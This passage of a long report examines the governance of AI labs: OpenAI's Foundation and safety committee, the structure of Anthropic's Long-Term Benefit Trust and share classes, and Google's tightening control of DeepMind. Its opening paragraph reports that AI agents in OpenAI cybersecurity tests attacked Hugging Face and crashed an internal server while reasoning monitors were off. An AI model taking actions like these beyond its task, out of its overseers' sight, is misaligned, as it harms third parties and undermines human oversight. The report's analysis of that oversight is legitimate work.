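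The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test because it happened before any release. On 27 June, OpenAI's security responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and three days later the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. The systems that normally monitor a model's reasoning were not running on these tests. The committee's remit covers both the development and release of OpenAI's models, so it could presumably have demanded better precautions. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but Not For Private Gain found no public record of whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs.

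It might not have had the time to look for them. Its members serve part-time, and as of September 2026 there was no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had no chief executive either, though it had hired people to make grants. When a lawyer asked Taylor at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he said it was a "grantmaking organization" and the company "ensures safety". A grantmaker has no obvious need for research staff, but a committee that must judge the work of several thousand people needs some experts of its own.

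### The same people on two boards

Critics object most strongly to the overlap between the boards. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Taylor chaired both. To remove the company's directors for neglecting the mission, the Foundation's directors would have had to remove themselves. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for such directors "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". David Vélez and Robin Vince, whose companies are significant customers of OpenAI, joined both boards in July 2026.

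OpenAI defends the overlap as avoiding "fragmented governance" and ensuring that the mission and commercial success advance together. The events of 2023 lend this some support, because the directors who dismissed Altman knew too little about the company and had little standing with its staff. Directors who attend the company's meetings should know more and have more standing. However, Kolter can attend those meetings as an observer with no duty to shareholders, so OpenAI could keep most of the benefit with fewer shared directors.

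The agreements require annual training for directors who serve on both boards, to remind them which duties they owe in each role. The agreements also require OpenAI to name, within a year, a second director who serves only the Foundation. It had not done so by early September 2026.

Later that month the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

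According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, Christiano has warned of a real risk of irreversible loss of human control in the near future, and said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Not For Private Gain called in 2025 for a new, independent director with relevant expertise, and he fits that description well.

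His appointment meets Delaware's condition that two Foundation directors stay off the company's board. California's memorandum refers to a "current" director in addition to Kolter, which, read strictly, might mean that an existing director had to give up a seat on the company's board. Officials are unlikely to insist on that when the new director is better qualified.

When the committee became independent in 2024, its four members were Kolter, D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. If all four remain, Christiano's arrival means that two of the five members have no seat on the company's board, up from one of four. The other three could still outvote them, but two technical experts who agreed that a model was dangerous would be hard to overrule quietly, and either could resign in public.

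### What the Foundation gave up with the cap

Removing the cap changed who would benefit if OpenAI became immensely valuable. The nonprofit gave up its claim on extreme profits in return for a much larger share of ordinary ones. OpenAI never disclosed all the caps, so illustrating this exchange requires a hypothetical example.

The nonprofit's 26% share gives it more than the old profit caps would have if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, but much less if OpenAI comes to dominate the economy, which was the possibility the caps were meant for. Suppose the caps let investors and employees take up to $1 trillion between them, and the nonprofit got 2% of profits until the caps were reached. If profits came to $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received $10 billion under the old arrangement, compared with $130 billion now. At about $1.35 trillion, it would receive about $350 billion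 under either arrangement. At $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the old arrangement, compared with $1.3 trillion now.

Mowshowitz argued before the deal that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, according to Transformer. OpenAI replies that the Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. The Foundation will receive these shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which would take growth of almost 17% a year, and the higher the price, the more shares it will receive. OpenAI says this makes the Foundation likely to be the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. But OpenAI has not published how many shares the warrant could provide, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the lost claim it replaces.

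Not For Private Gain also warns that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution, which might affect the committee's judgement. The Foundation also has a reason to be cautious, because it would lose heavily from an accident that ruined the company. Still, the nonprofit's directors had less reason to worry about the share price under the old cap than they do now that the nonprofit's wealth is tied to it.

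OpenAI's broader defence is that the money makes the charity far more useful. Altman testified that hard work had created an "extremely large charity", according to Fortune (2026). The Foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from the risks of AI. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in its first year of grants, when its stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion. Grants on that scale could do much good, but they would not make a particular OpenAI model safer.

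Much else about the arrangement is secret. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or the 2024 board resolution that defines its powers. It has not explained which decisions count as matters of "safety and security", although both the committee's authority and the ban on considering shareholders' returns depend on those words. The attorneys general know more than the public. OpenAI must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, and the first was due by late October 2026.

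### Musk's lawsuit and the planned listing

Musk's case could have undone the restructuring. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity he had funded into a business for their own gain. He wanted the court to award tens of billions of dollars in damages, reverse the conversion, and remove both men from their posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI said he was trying to damage a competitor of his own company, xAI. Altman testified that Musk himself had repeatedly tried to have Tesla absorb OpenAI.

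After a three-week trial in Oakland, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims, without deciding whether OpenAI's conversion had betrayed the charity's purpose. She had told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The case contributed to public oversight mainly by requiring OpenAI's leaders, including Kolter, to testify under oath.

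Three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed papers for a stock market listing. It had not settled on a date and said "it may be a while", according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). The company was valued at $852 billion and was still spending more than it earned. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told O'Brien that OpenAI had few other ways to raise the enormous capital it needs. By September, the press expected a listing in 2027 or sooner.

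A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. Nothing in California's memorandum makes the special shares lapse when the company goes public, and directors would still have a duty to ignore shareholders' returns on safety matters. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm this publicly, along with the survival of the committee's contract. The daily share price would make a delay more costly for employees and investors, the two groups that helped to bring Altman back in 2023. The memorandum also lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the special shares, though it would presumably have to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice.

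## A public benefit corporation with an independent trust: Anthropic

Anthropic's structure avoids two problems with OpenAI's, where most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and the Foundation grows richer when the company does. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic also went public before OpenAI, so it will be the first to find out how well such a structure holds up once anyone can buy the shares.

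### What the trust does

The lawyers who drew up the trust explained the founders' reasons in 2023 on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful. Shareholders normally choose a company's directors, and few shareholders want their company to slow down. The trust lets people who gain nothing from a higher share price choose most of the directors.

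In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. It describes the trust's purpose as helping to ensure that managers responsibly balance the company's goals. The trust has seats for five trustees, who are meant to bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

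Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. They serve one-year terms and can stay on indefinitely, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus. Trustees with no stake in the company could still receive a fee for their work, but a fixed fee would not rise with Anthropic's profits.

The trustees' main power is to elect and remove directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially on AI's risks and its effects on society. Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade the directors to halt a release, or replace them, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can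 halt one itself.

To use that power in time, the trustees need to know what the company is planning. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that the charter in force shortly before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. If Anthropic planned to hand a powerful model to another company, for example, the trustees could press the directors to refuse. Bilanz went further in October, reporting that the trust could block major decisions.

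### How the trust gained its majority

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trust's power to choose directors would grow over time. Pasricha's *The People With Power at AI Pioneer Anthropic* reports that at an early stage the trust controlled one of five board seats and was due to control three at an unspecified date. Since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of the seven directors.

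On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the company's board, and that the trust's appointees were now a majority. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who had been following the trust's progress, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elected most of the board.

The trust's directors lost their majority in May, when one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest. By early October the trustees had not replaced him, so the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. In the three years up to then, the trust's directors had held a majority for only a few weeks.

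### Five classes of shares

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). Its new charter separates the right to a share of the profits from the right to vote. Some classes of shares have only one of these rights, and two classes consist of a single share each.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust, as a single share | Four of the seven directors | No |
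| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, as a single share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors | No |
| A | The public, employees and the founders | The other 49.9% of that vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

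The trust and the founders therefore choose the whole board between them. Amazon and Google own 28% of the stock, according to Zinner, but have no say in who runs the company. If either sells shares to an unconnected buyer, those shares generally turn into Class A and gain a vote. That would not reduce the founders' voting power, because the Class A shares together have 49.9% of the vote, however many there are.

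Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Each stake is worth almost $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. Class F shares let them do so without losing control, whereas founders without such shares would gradually lose votes as they gave their holdings away.

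Founder control is common in technology. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. It is much rarer for people who own none of the company to elect most of its board.

Because of the trust's majority, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on the board's nominating and governance committee. The trustees must tell that committee before they appoint a new trustee, which gives Amodei a chance to object to a candidate before the appointment is final, though not a veto.

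### If shareholders want something the founders oppose

Suppose investors are tired of delays and propose that Anthropic stop holding back models for safety reasons unless a regulator requires it. Holders of 90% of the Class A votes support the proposal, and the founders use Class F to oppose it. The proposal gets 0.9 × 49.9%, or about 45% of the vote, and fails. If every Class A share had supported it, it would still have failed, with 49.9%.

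The founders decide among themselves how to cast their 50.1% of the vote. If they cannot reach a majority, Class F generally follows the Class A vote. A proposal with 60% support among Class A shares would then get 60% of the whole vote and pass. Outside shareholders can therefore decide the result only when the founders are divided.

With all seven founders involved, four can control Class F. The rule counts only the founders who remain, so if only three were left, two could control it. Investors who lose a vote can sell their shares or, if they hold enough stock, sue over how the board balances interests, but they cannot replace the directors.

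### If the board disagrees about delaying a model

If Anthropic's chief executive wanted to release a profitable new model with doubtful safeguards and some directors wanted to wait, the decision might not reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to refer such decisions to the directors.

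The board can still consider the question, and it can dismiss a chief executive who ignores its answer. It has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the trust fills.

If all four directors elected by the trust vote for a delay and the other three vote against, the board delays the release. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to replace the four, because only the trust elects and removes them. But if one of the four sides with the chief executive, the board approves the release by four votes to three. The trustees could replace that director afterwards, but customers might already be using the model by then.

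A vacancy in one of the trust's four seats could also change the result, by making the vote three to three. Under the charter in force in October, the chief executive would break the tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. While Kreps's seat was empty, the trust's directors could therefore have voted together and still lost to the chief executive, whom they were supposed to oversee.

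According to Zinner, one of the trust's four board seats requires additional approval, so the trust can fill only three on its own authority. The directors it chooses do not take orders from the trustees. They have the same duty as the rest of the board to balance profit against the public benefit, and may honestly conclude that the model should be released.

### If somebody tries to override the trust

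Public investors cannot remove the trust by themselves. They cannot outvote the founders, and under the charter in force in October, the trust's special share could be converted into an ordinary one only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several share classes. Stokel-Walker writes that, since the listing, changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several parties.

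The founders have a better chance of overruling the trust, but they need the employees' help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the two groups can do it together. The employees' votes come from Class E shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that these shares would serve as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

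In his summary of the filing, Mowshowitz names the two groups but not the majority they need. It can't be inferred from the thresholds that applied before the listing, because those were for different classes of shares. The founders would need 501 of every 1,000 employee votes if a simple majority were enough, but 667 under a two-thirds rule, in which case 334 votes against them would preserve the trust.

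Employees could use this power for or against safety. If the founders wanted to abolish the trust to please investors, employees who had joined Anthropic because they worried about AI could refuse to help. But if the trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive for taking too many risks, a workforce as united as OpenAI's was behind Altman would meet almost any voting threshold. Instead of threatening to resign, as OpenAI's employees did, it might be able to vote with the founders against the trust.

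The case for an override is that only trustees elect other trustees. Without an override, the company could not correct a trust that had become incompetent or lost interest in its purpose. The lawyers who designed the trust therefore included a "failsafe" in 2023, which at that time depended on stockholders.

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticised that earlier version because stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. It argued that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Since the listing, much of this objection no longer applies to outside investors, because they have too few votes to win a general vote against the founders. The trust's independence from the founders and staff is more doubtful.

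### When most of the founders have left

According to Lichtenberg, the founders' special vote ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their jointly owned company for 90 days. General votes then pass to the Class A shareholders, who can elect three directors and approve proposals without the founders' consent. Vonk (2026) notes in *Anthropic goes public* that this could happen in five years or in thirty.

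Anthropic will also divide its directors into three groups of similar size, serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. If the three seats chosen by shareholders are spread evenly among the groups, an investor who bought most of the Class A shares would need three annual elections to replace all three directors, and would still face a majority elected by the trust. American companies once widely used staggered elections to discourage hostile takeovers, though most large ones have now abandoned them.

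The trust's own share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. The trustees would then matter much more than they do today. They would choose most of the directors and their own successors, without those founders, who had shared power with them and had personal reasons to care about the original mission.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone else acquires the trust's share. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, as KSL reports, but these would protect the mission much less than a trust committed to it.

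### The trustees themselves

Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission, but could also raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people to make such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Since each group of trustees elects the next, the founders' first choices may keep shaping the trust long after those trustees have left.

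Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. His experience suits the job, but if trustees can expect to be considered for senior posts, they have a reason to stay on good terms with the executives. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for several years after they leave the trust would remove most of this problem.

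The four trustees in office at the time of the October filing were well known in other fields:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who shared in the discovery that the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

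None of them became known for work on AI safety, although it is the first kind of expertise that Anthropic's filing mentions. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, "not an AI safety body".

The trustees' main job is to choose directors, and people who have run large institutions may be good at that. Bernanke led a central bank that often has to make unpopular decisions, and Stubbs advises the US government on defence and technology. But trustees who advise on AI risk also need to recognise when a reassuring technical briefing leaves out something important. One specialist among the five could help the others do this.

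Jason Matheny left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with the policy work of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Paul Christiano, an early trustee, stepped down in April 2024 to work for the US government and later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. An update to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* listed three remaining trustees and said that replacements would follow "in due course".

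The trust still had an empty seat when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Four trustees can split evenly over whether to replace a director, and Kreps's seat shows how a vacancy can affect the board. Careful searches take time, especially when candidates must have no financial interest in one of the world's most valuable companies. But the trustees could keep a list of people ready to serve, since vacancies are the one problem they can largely prevent by themselves.

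All this was hard to judge before the listing because the agreement that governs the trust was not public, and neither was a separate voting agreement that the trust had apparently joined. loops pointed out that the voting agreement might oblige the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. In an earlier analysis, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, AI Lab Watch expected most of the stockholders' power over the trust to come from the unpublished trust agreement, especially from their right to "enforce" it.

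It is also unclear who would use a right of enforcement if the trustees neglected their purpose. State attorneys general oversee OpenAI's Foundation and have signed agreements with it, but Anthropic has made no such agreement about its trust. A stockholder might object if the trust harmed the share price, but would have less reason to object if the trustees failed to act on a danger to the public.

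### The case for the design

Anthropic argues in its filing that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They started the company because of that mission, and Class F prevents a hostile investor from removing them for spending money on it. The trust gives people outside the company a say over the founders, and it will outlast the founders. According to KSL, the company told regulators that its provisions for the distant future were meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

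Founder control protects safety work against investors who want higher profits, but not against recklessness by the founders themselves. Each founder has billions of dollars in shares, and they believe that being ahead helps Anthropic influence its rivals, so they could persuade themselves that a risky release was necessary. The trust is the main internal check on this, so the founders' role in any override of the trust is very important.

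Frazier called the arrangement "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen". The trustees are more independent of Anthropic than most directors of OpenAI's Foundation are of OpenAI, but they have less power over their company. Anthropic's directors are also allowed to consider shareholders' returns, even when they make decisions about safety.

Investors have often done well in founder-controlled companies, though they may object to having so little influence. According to Ritter's figures, since 1980 technology companies with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years of trading, while those with a single class have fallen 2.4 points behind. This doesn't prove that founder control caused the difference, because the companies whose investors accept such terms may be the most promising ones. But the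 figures do suggest that Anthropic can raise money without giving investors more power.

Vonk objects more broadly that seven founders and five trustees decide what happens to a system that millions of people rely on, and that the structure disables shareholder oversight by design. He concludes that only governments are left to oversee the founders and trustees. Shareholders would not be an obvious source of caution, but neither the founders nor the trustees have to answer to the public.

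### Pressure from the stock market

The trust's clearest effect so far has been through its appointment of directors with experience of running large companies, including one from an industry where regulators must approve products before sale. There is no public example of the trust forcing Anthropic to delay a model against its executives' wishes. Outsiders cannot tell whether the trust has influenced decisions through private advice, has been satisfied with the executives' caution, or has little influence.

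Anthropic has held back models on its own initiative. In a letter published with the prospectus, the founders reserve the option to move more slowly for the sake of safety, even if this weakens their competitive position. Vonk reports that they give the example of a model they initially kept from wide release because of its cybersecurity abilities. Investors who bought shares after reading the letter have little ground to complain that they were not warned about delays. But the letter does not oblige the company to slow down.

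In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discussed what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. She wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink some of their safeguards as they competed with Chinese models that answer almost anything.

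Anthropic has little precedent to follow. The listed public benefit corporations that ABC News mentions, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are tiny by comparison, and their mistakes do not endanger everyone. It is also hard to tell whether Anthropic is serving humanity's long-term benefit. Profits are reported every quarter, but experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure that benefit.

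Bills for computing power make delays expensive for Anthropic. According to Zinner, the company has about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026, or nearly $6 billion a month, whether or not it has a new model to sell. Its commitments total around $900 billion, spread over a much longer period. But the listing and a private share sale raised about $117 billion after fees, enough to cover some 20 months of payments at the first year's rate. The company could afford a delay of several months more easily than before it went public, provided that customers did not leave during it.

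A longer delay would be harder. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Directors who wanted to slow that research for safety reasons would oppose what he calls the core of the business plan. They would have to show that the danger justified the risk of falling behind, probably before anyone had clear evidence of the danger.

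Impatient investors can't vote for a different policy, but they can sell their shares, and a falling price would affect the people who do have power. Each founder's fortune changes by about $240 million for every dollar the share price moves. The founders need employees' support to override the trust, and many employees own ordinary shares as well as their special votes. These employees may have much of their savings in the stock, so a costly delay would hurt them too.

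## Parent companies, founders and investors

A lab inside a rich company can work for years without selling shares or products of its own, but its owner can overrule it. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders spent several of the years since then trying to win some independence. Meta and SpaceX, the parent of xAI, each have a founder who holds most of the votes.

### The terms of DeepMind's sale

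Google bought DeepMind for about $600 million, though DeepMind did not have to sell. According to Hodson's 2019 magazine article *DeepMind and Google*, it had plenty of cash, and Demis Hassabis had sketched out a plan to pay for research by designing games. But Google had far more money and computing power, and Hassabis disliked spending time on fundraising, as recounted in *Book review*, a post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind.

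DeepMind chose to sell to Google although Facebook had offered more. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind who did not see the details of the negotiations, said in an article carried by the Oxford Martin School that this was partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board. Efrati (2014) reported the promise in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* on 26 January 2014, as news of the sale came out.

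The two companies also signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which remained secret until Hodson described it five years later. Under the agreement, a panel called the Ethics Board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most dangerous technology. Neither company named the panel's members, but another source said all three of DeepMind's founders were among them.

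The contract had several weaknesses. It covered only AGI, so Google was apparently free to use anything that fell short of it, and the public never learned how the contract defined the term. Google's parent, Alphabet, was DeepMind's only shareholder, so it could choose the directors who would have to enforce the contract against it. Unlike with OpenAI's Foundation, no attorney general had a duty to step in. Because the terms were secret, outsiders could not have known whether Google had broken them.

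DeepMind's founders also had some informal power. Many researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Google would rather have them at DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. This power probably protected the lab at least as well as the contract did, but only while Hassabis wanted to stay and his staff would have followed him out.

### How Google tightened its control

The first part of DeepMind that Google took over was its health division, which had nothing to do with AGI. DeepMind set up the division in 2016, and its app, Streams, warned hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. Mustafa Suleyman, who led the division, promised that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts or products, and appointed a panel of outsiders to review the division's work. One of them, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017, worried that the panel was there more for show than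 for oversight. People familiar with the episode told Hodson that Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for powers like those of a company director. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this, and the panel's chair replied that its members had something better, the freedom to speak publicly.

They used that freedom in July 2018 to say publicly that DeepMind needed to do more to establish its independence from Google, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears*. Four months later Google took over DeepMind's health division, giving the partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent. The panel could not stop Google from reorganising the company.

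DeepMind's leaders had meanwhile spent years negotiating an independent legal structure for the whole lab, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Their proposals included a partial spin-off and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. Google ended the talks in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) explains that such a structure made little financial sense for Google, which had bought the lab and was still paying for its losses. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

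Google had little reason to give up control of DeepMind once it owned the company. The founders' bargaining position was strongest in 2013, when they could still have sold to Facebook or not sold at all. A lab that wants an independent safety body probably has to set one up before a sale, with its own legal powers and members the buyer cannot replace.

ChatGPT then made DeepMind much more important to its owner. Google declared a "code red" in late 2022, and in April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis led the combined lab, which gave him authority over much more of Google's research. But the lab now built Gemini, the model behind many of Google's products. The 2014 agreement assumed that DeepMind had its own core technology, but that technology is now mixed with Google's and would be very hard to separate.

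On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Nobody replaced him as chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, runs the lab from California as a senior vice president and reports to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said the lab was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving to California and said the lab would keep separate leadership and autonomy over its research.

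The engineers spoke anonymously and may have been upset about losing a leader. However, the change came after Gemini 3.5 Pro, then Google's next big model, had missed three release deadlines, and one of the engineers said Google usually responds to poor performance with a huge reorganisation. If so, a lab like DeepMind can expect the least independence when it is behind its rivals, which is also when it is most tempted to cut safety.

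Staff have tried to resist Google's decisions. In February 2025 Google dropped a public commitment not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. More than 580 employees asked Pichai to reconsider, and Alex Turner, a member of DeepMind's safety team, resigned after months of arguing against the deal internally. Some of the London staff began campaigning for a union, which Google declined to recognise voluntarily. A union could make such decisions harder for Google, but it could not veto them.

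### Who reviews safety at Google DeepMind

Several internal bodies now review the lab's work. The table draws on Google's *Progress Report* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*.

| Body | Who runs it or sits on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Google DeepMind | Approves the release of models |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chaired by the lab's chief operating officer and its vice president for responsibility | Checks projects against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams |
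| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg, a co-founder | Recommends precautions against extreme risks |
| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior managers and directors of Alphabet | Advises Alphabet's board and managers on the long-term effects of AGI |

Only the Launch Review forum approves releases, and it belongs to the lab whose models it reviews. The two safety councils have experienced leaders, but all work for the company. Google can also rewrite the principles that the Responsibility and Safety Council applies, as it did when it dropped the commitment on weapons. Google's description of these bodies does not mention the 2014 Ethics Board.

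The AGI Futures Council is the only one that includes members of Alphabet's board, which could stop a release. But the council only makes recommendations, and Alphabet's directors answer to shareholders, with the company's two founders holding about half the votes. Google also launched a DeepMind Institute in September 2026. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a forum where Google's own and outside researchers can discuss the biggest questions about AGI. The institute may produce useful criticism, but it does not review releases.

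Before releasing Gemini 3, Google DeepMind gave early access to Britain's AI Security Institute, obtained assessments from Apollo Research and others, and published why it thought the model was safe to release. But if the lab's managers and the head of Google all wanted to release a model that these evaluators thought dangerous, only Alphabet's board could stop them internally.

### Founder control at Meta and xAI

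Founders usually keep control by holding shares with extra votes. A founder who owns 13% of a company in shares with ten votes each has about 60% of the votes if everyone else's shares have one vote. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in much this way. Its directors could legally dismiss him, but he could vote them out first, and the other shareholders could not stop him even if they all voted against him.

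Meta's safety policy therefore depends largely on what Zuckerberg believes. Meta has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust, and no other group inside the company could make him keep the limits in its safety framework if he came to think they were too strict.

Musk has similar control over xAI through SpaceX, whose directors must also oversee a rocket business and a satellite network. He had already given up xAI's status as a public benefit corporation in 2024, the year he first sued OpenAI, alleging that it had betrayed its charitable purpose.

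Losing that status probably made little practical difference, because Musk can replace the directors and they are unlikely to defy him with or without it. But the change shows how easily an owner can remove such a commitment when nobody else has to agree.

xAI and Meta can compete with labs that have more elaborate structures. Micah Hill-Smith, chief executive of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that in August 2026 the firm ranked the best models from both xAI and Meta above Gemini 3.6 Flash, then the strongest model Google had released. The judgement of the two companies' founders therefore affects the risk from AI as a whole.

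### The case for a single owner

DeepMind's early years show how useful a rich parent company can be. In 2017 the lab spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million, even after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million. An independent company with those losses would have had to find new investors or start selling something. Alphabet's funding let DeepMind work on Go and the structure of proteins without knowing whether either would ever make money.

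A parent with other businesses may also have less need to win the AI race. Hill-Smith said having the best model is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do well from AI even if its models were not at the frontier, because it also owns chips, a cloud service and products. Gan's racing model implies that a lab with less to gain from winning should accept longer delays.

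DeepMind's staff still feel pressure to compete. One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time "because it is a race". Alphabet will not go bankrupt if Gemini falls behind, but its managers want to win, and they can move money elsewhere. Hodson notes that Alphabet put Google Fiber, its internet service, on hold when it became clear that the investment would take decades to pay off.

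The other advantage is that one person can make a decision and keep to it. OpenAI's board, by contrast, dismissed Altman but could not keep him out. If Zuckerberg or Musk decided to stop training new models, no shareholder could outvote him. This control would help if the labs ever agreed to slow down together, because each would need to believe the others could keep their word. Having one person in charge also makes clear who is responsible if something goes wrong.

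But the same power lets a founder refuse to slow down, or later abandon an agreement. Founders can be wrong about the size of a risk, and their shares give them a reason to underestimate it. An independent body would sometimes be wrong too, and might delay safe models, which would lose money and time. But releasing a dangerous model could do permanent harm, so the case for a second opinion gets stronger as models become more capable.

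### Influence without votes

OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company, but both depend on much larger companies for money and computing power. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI is probably worth at least $200 billion, judging by the value of the Foundation's slightly smaller stake. In the October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, supply it with their own chips and sell Claude to their cloud customers.

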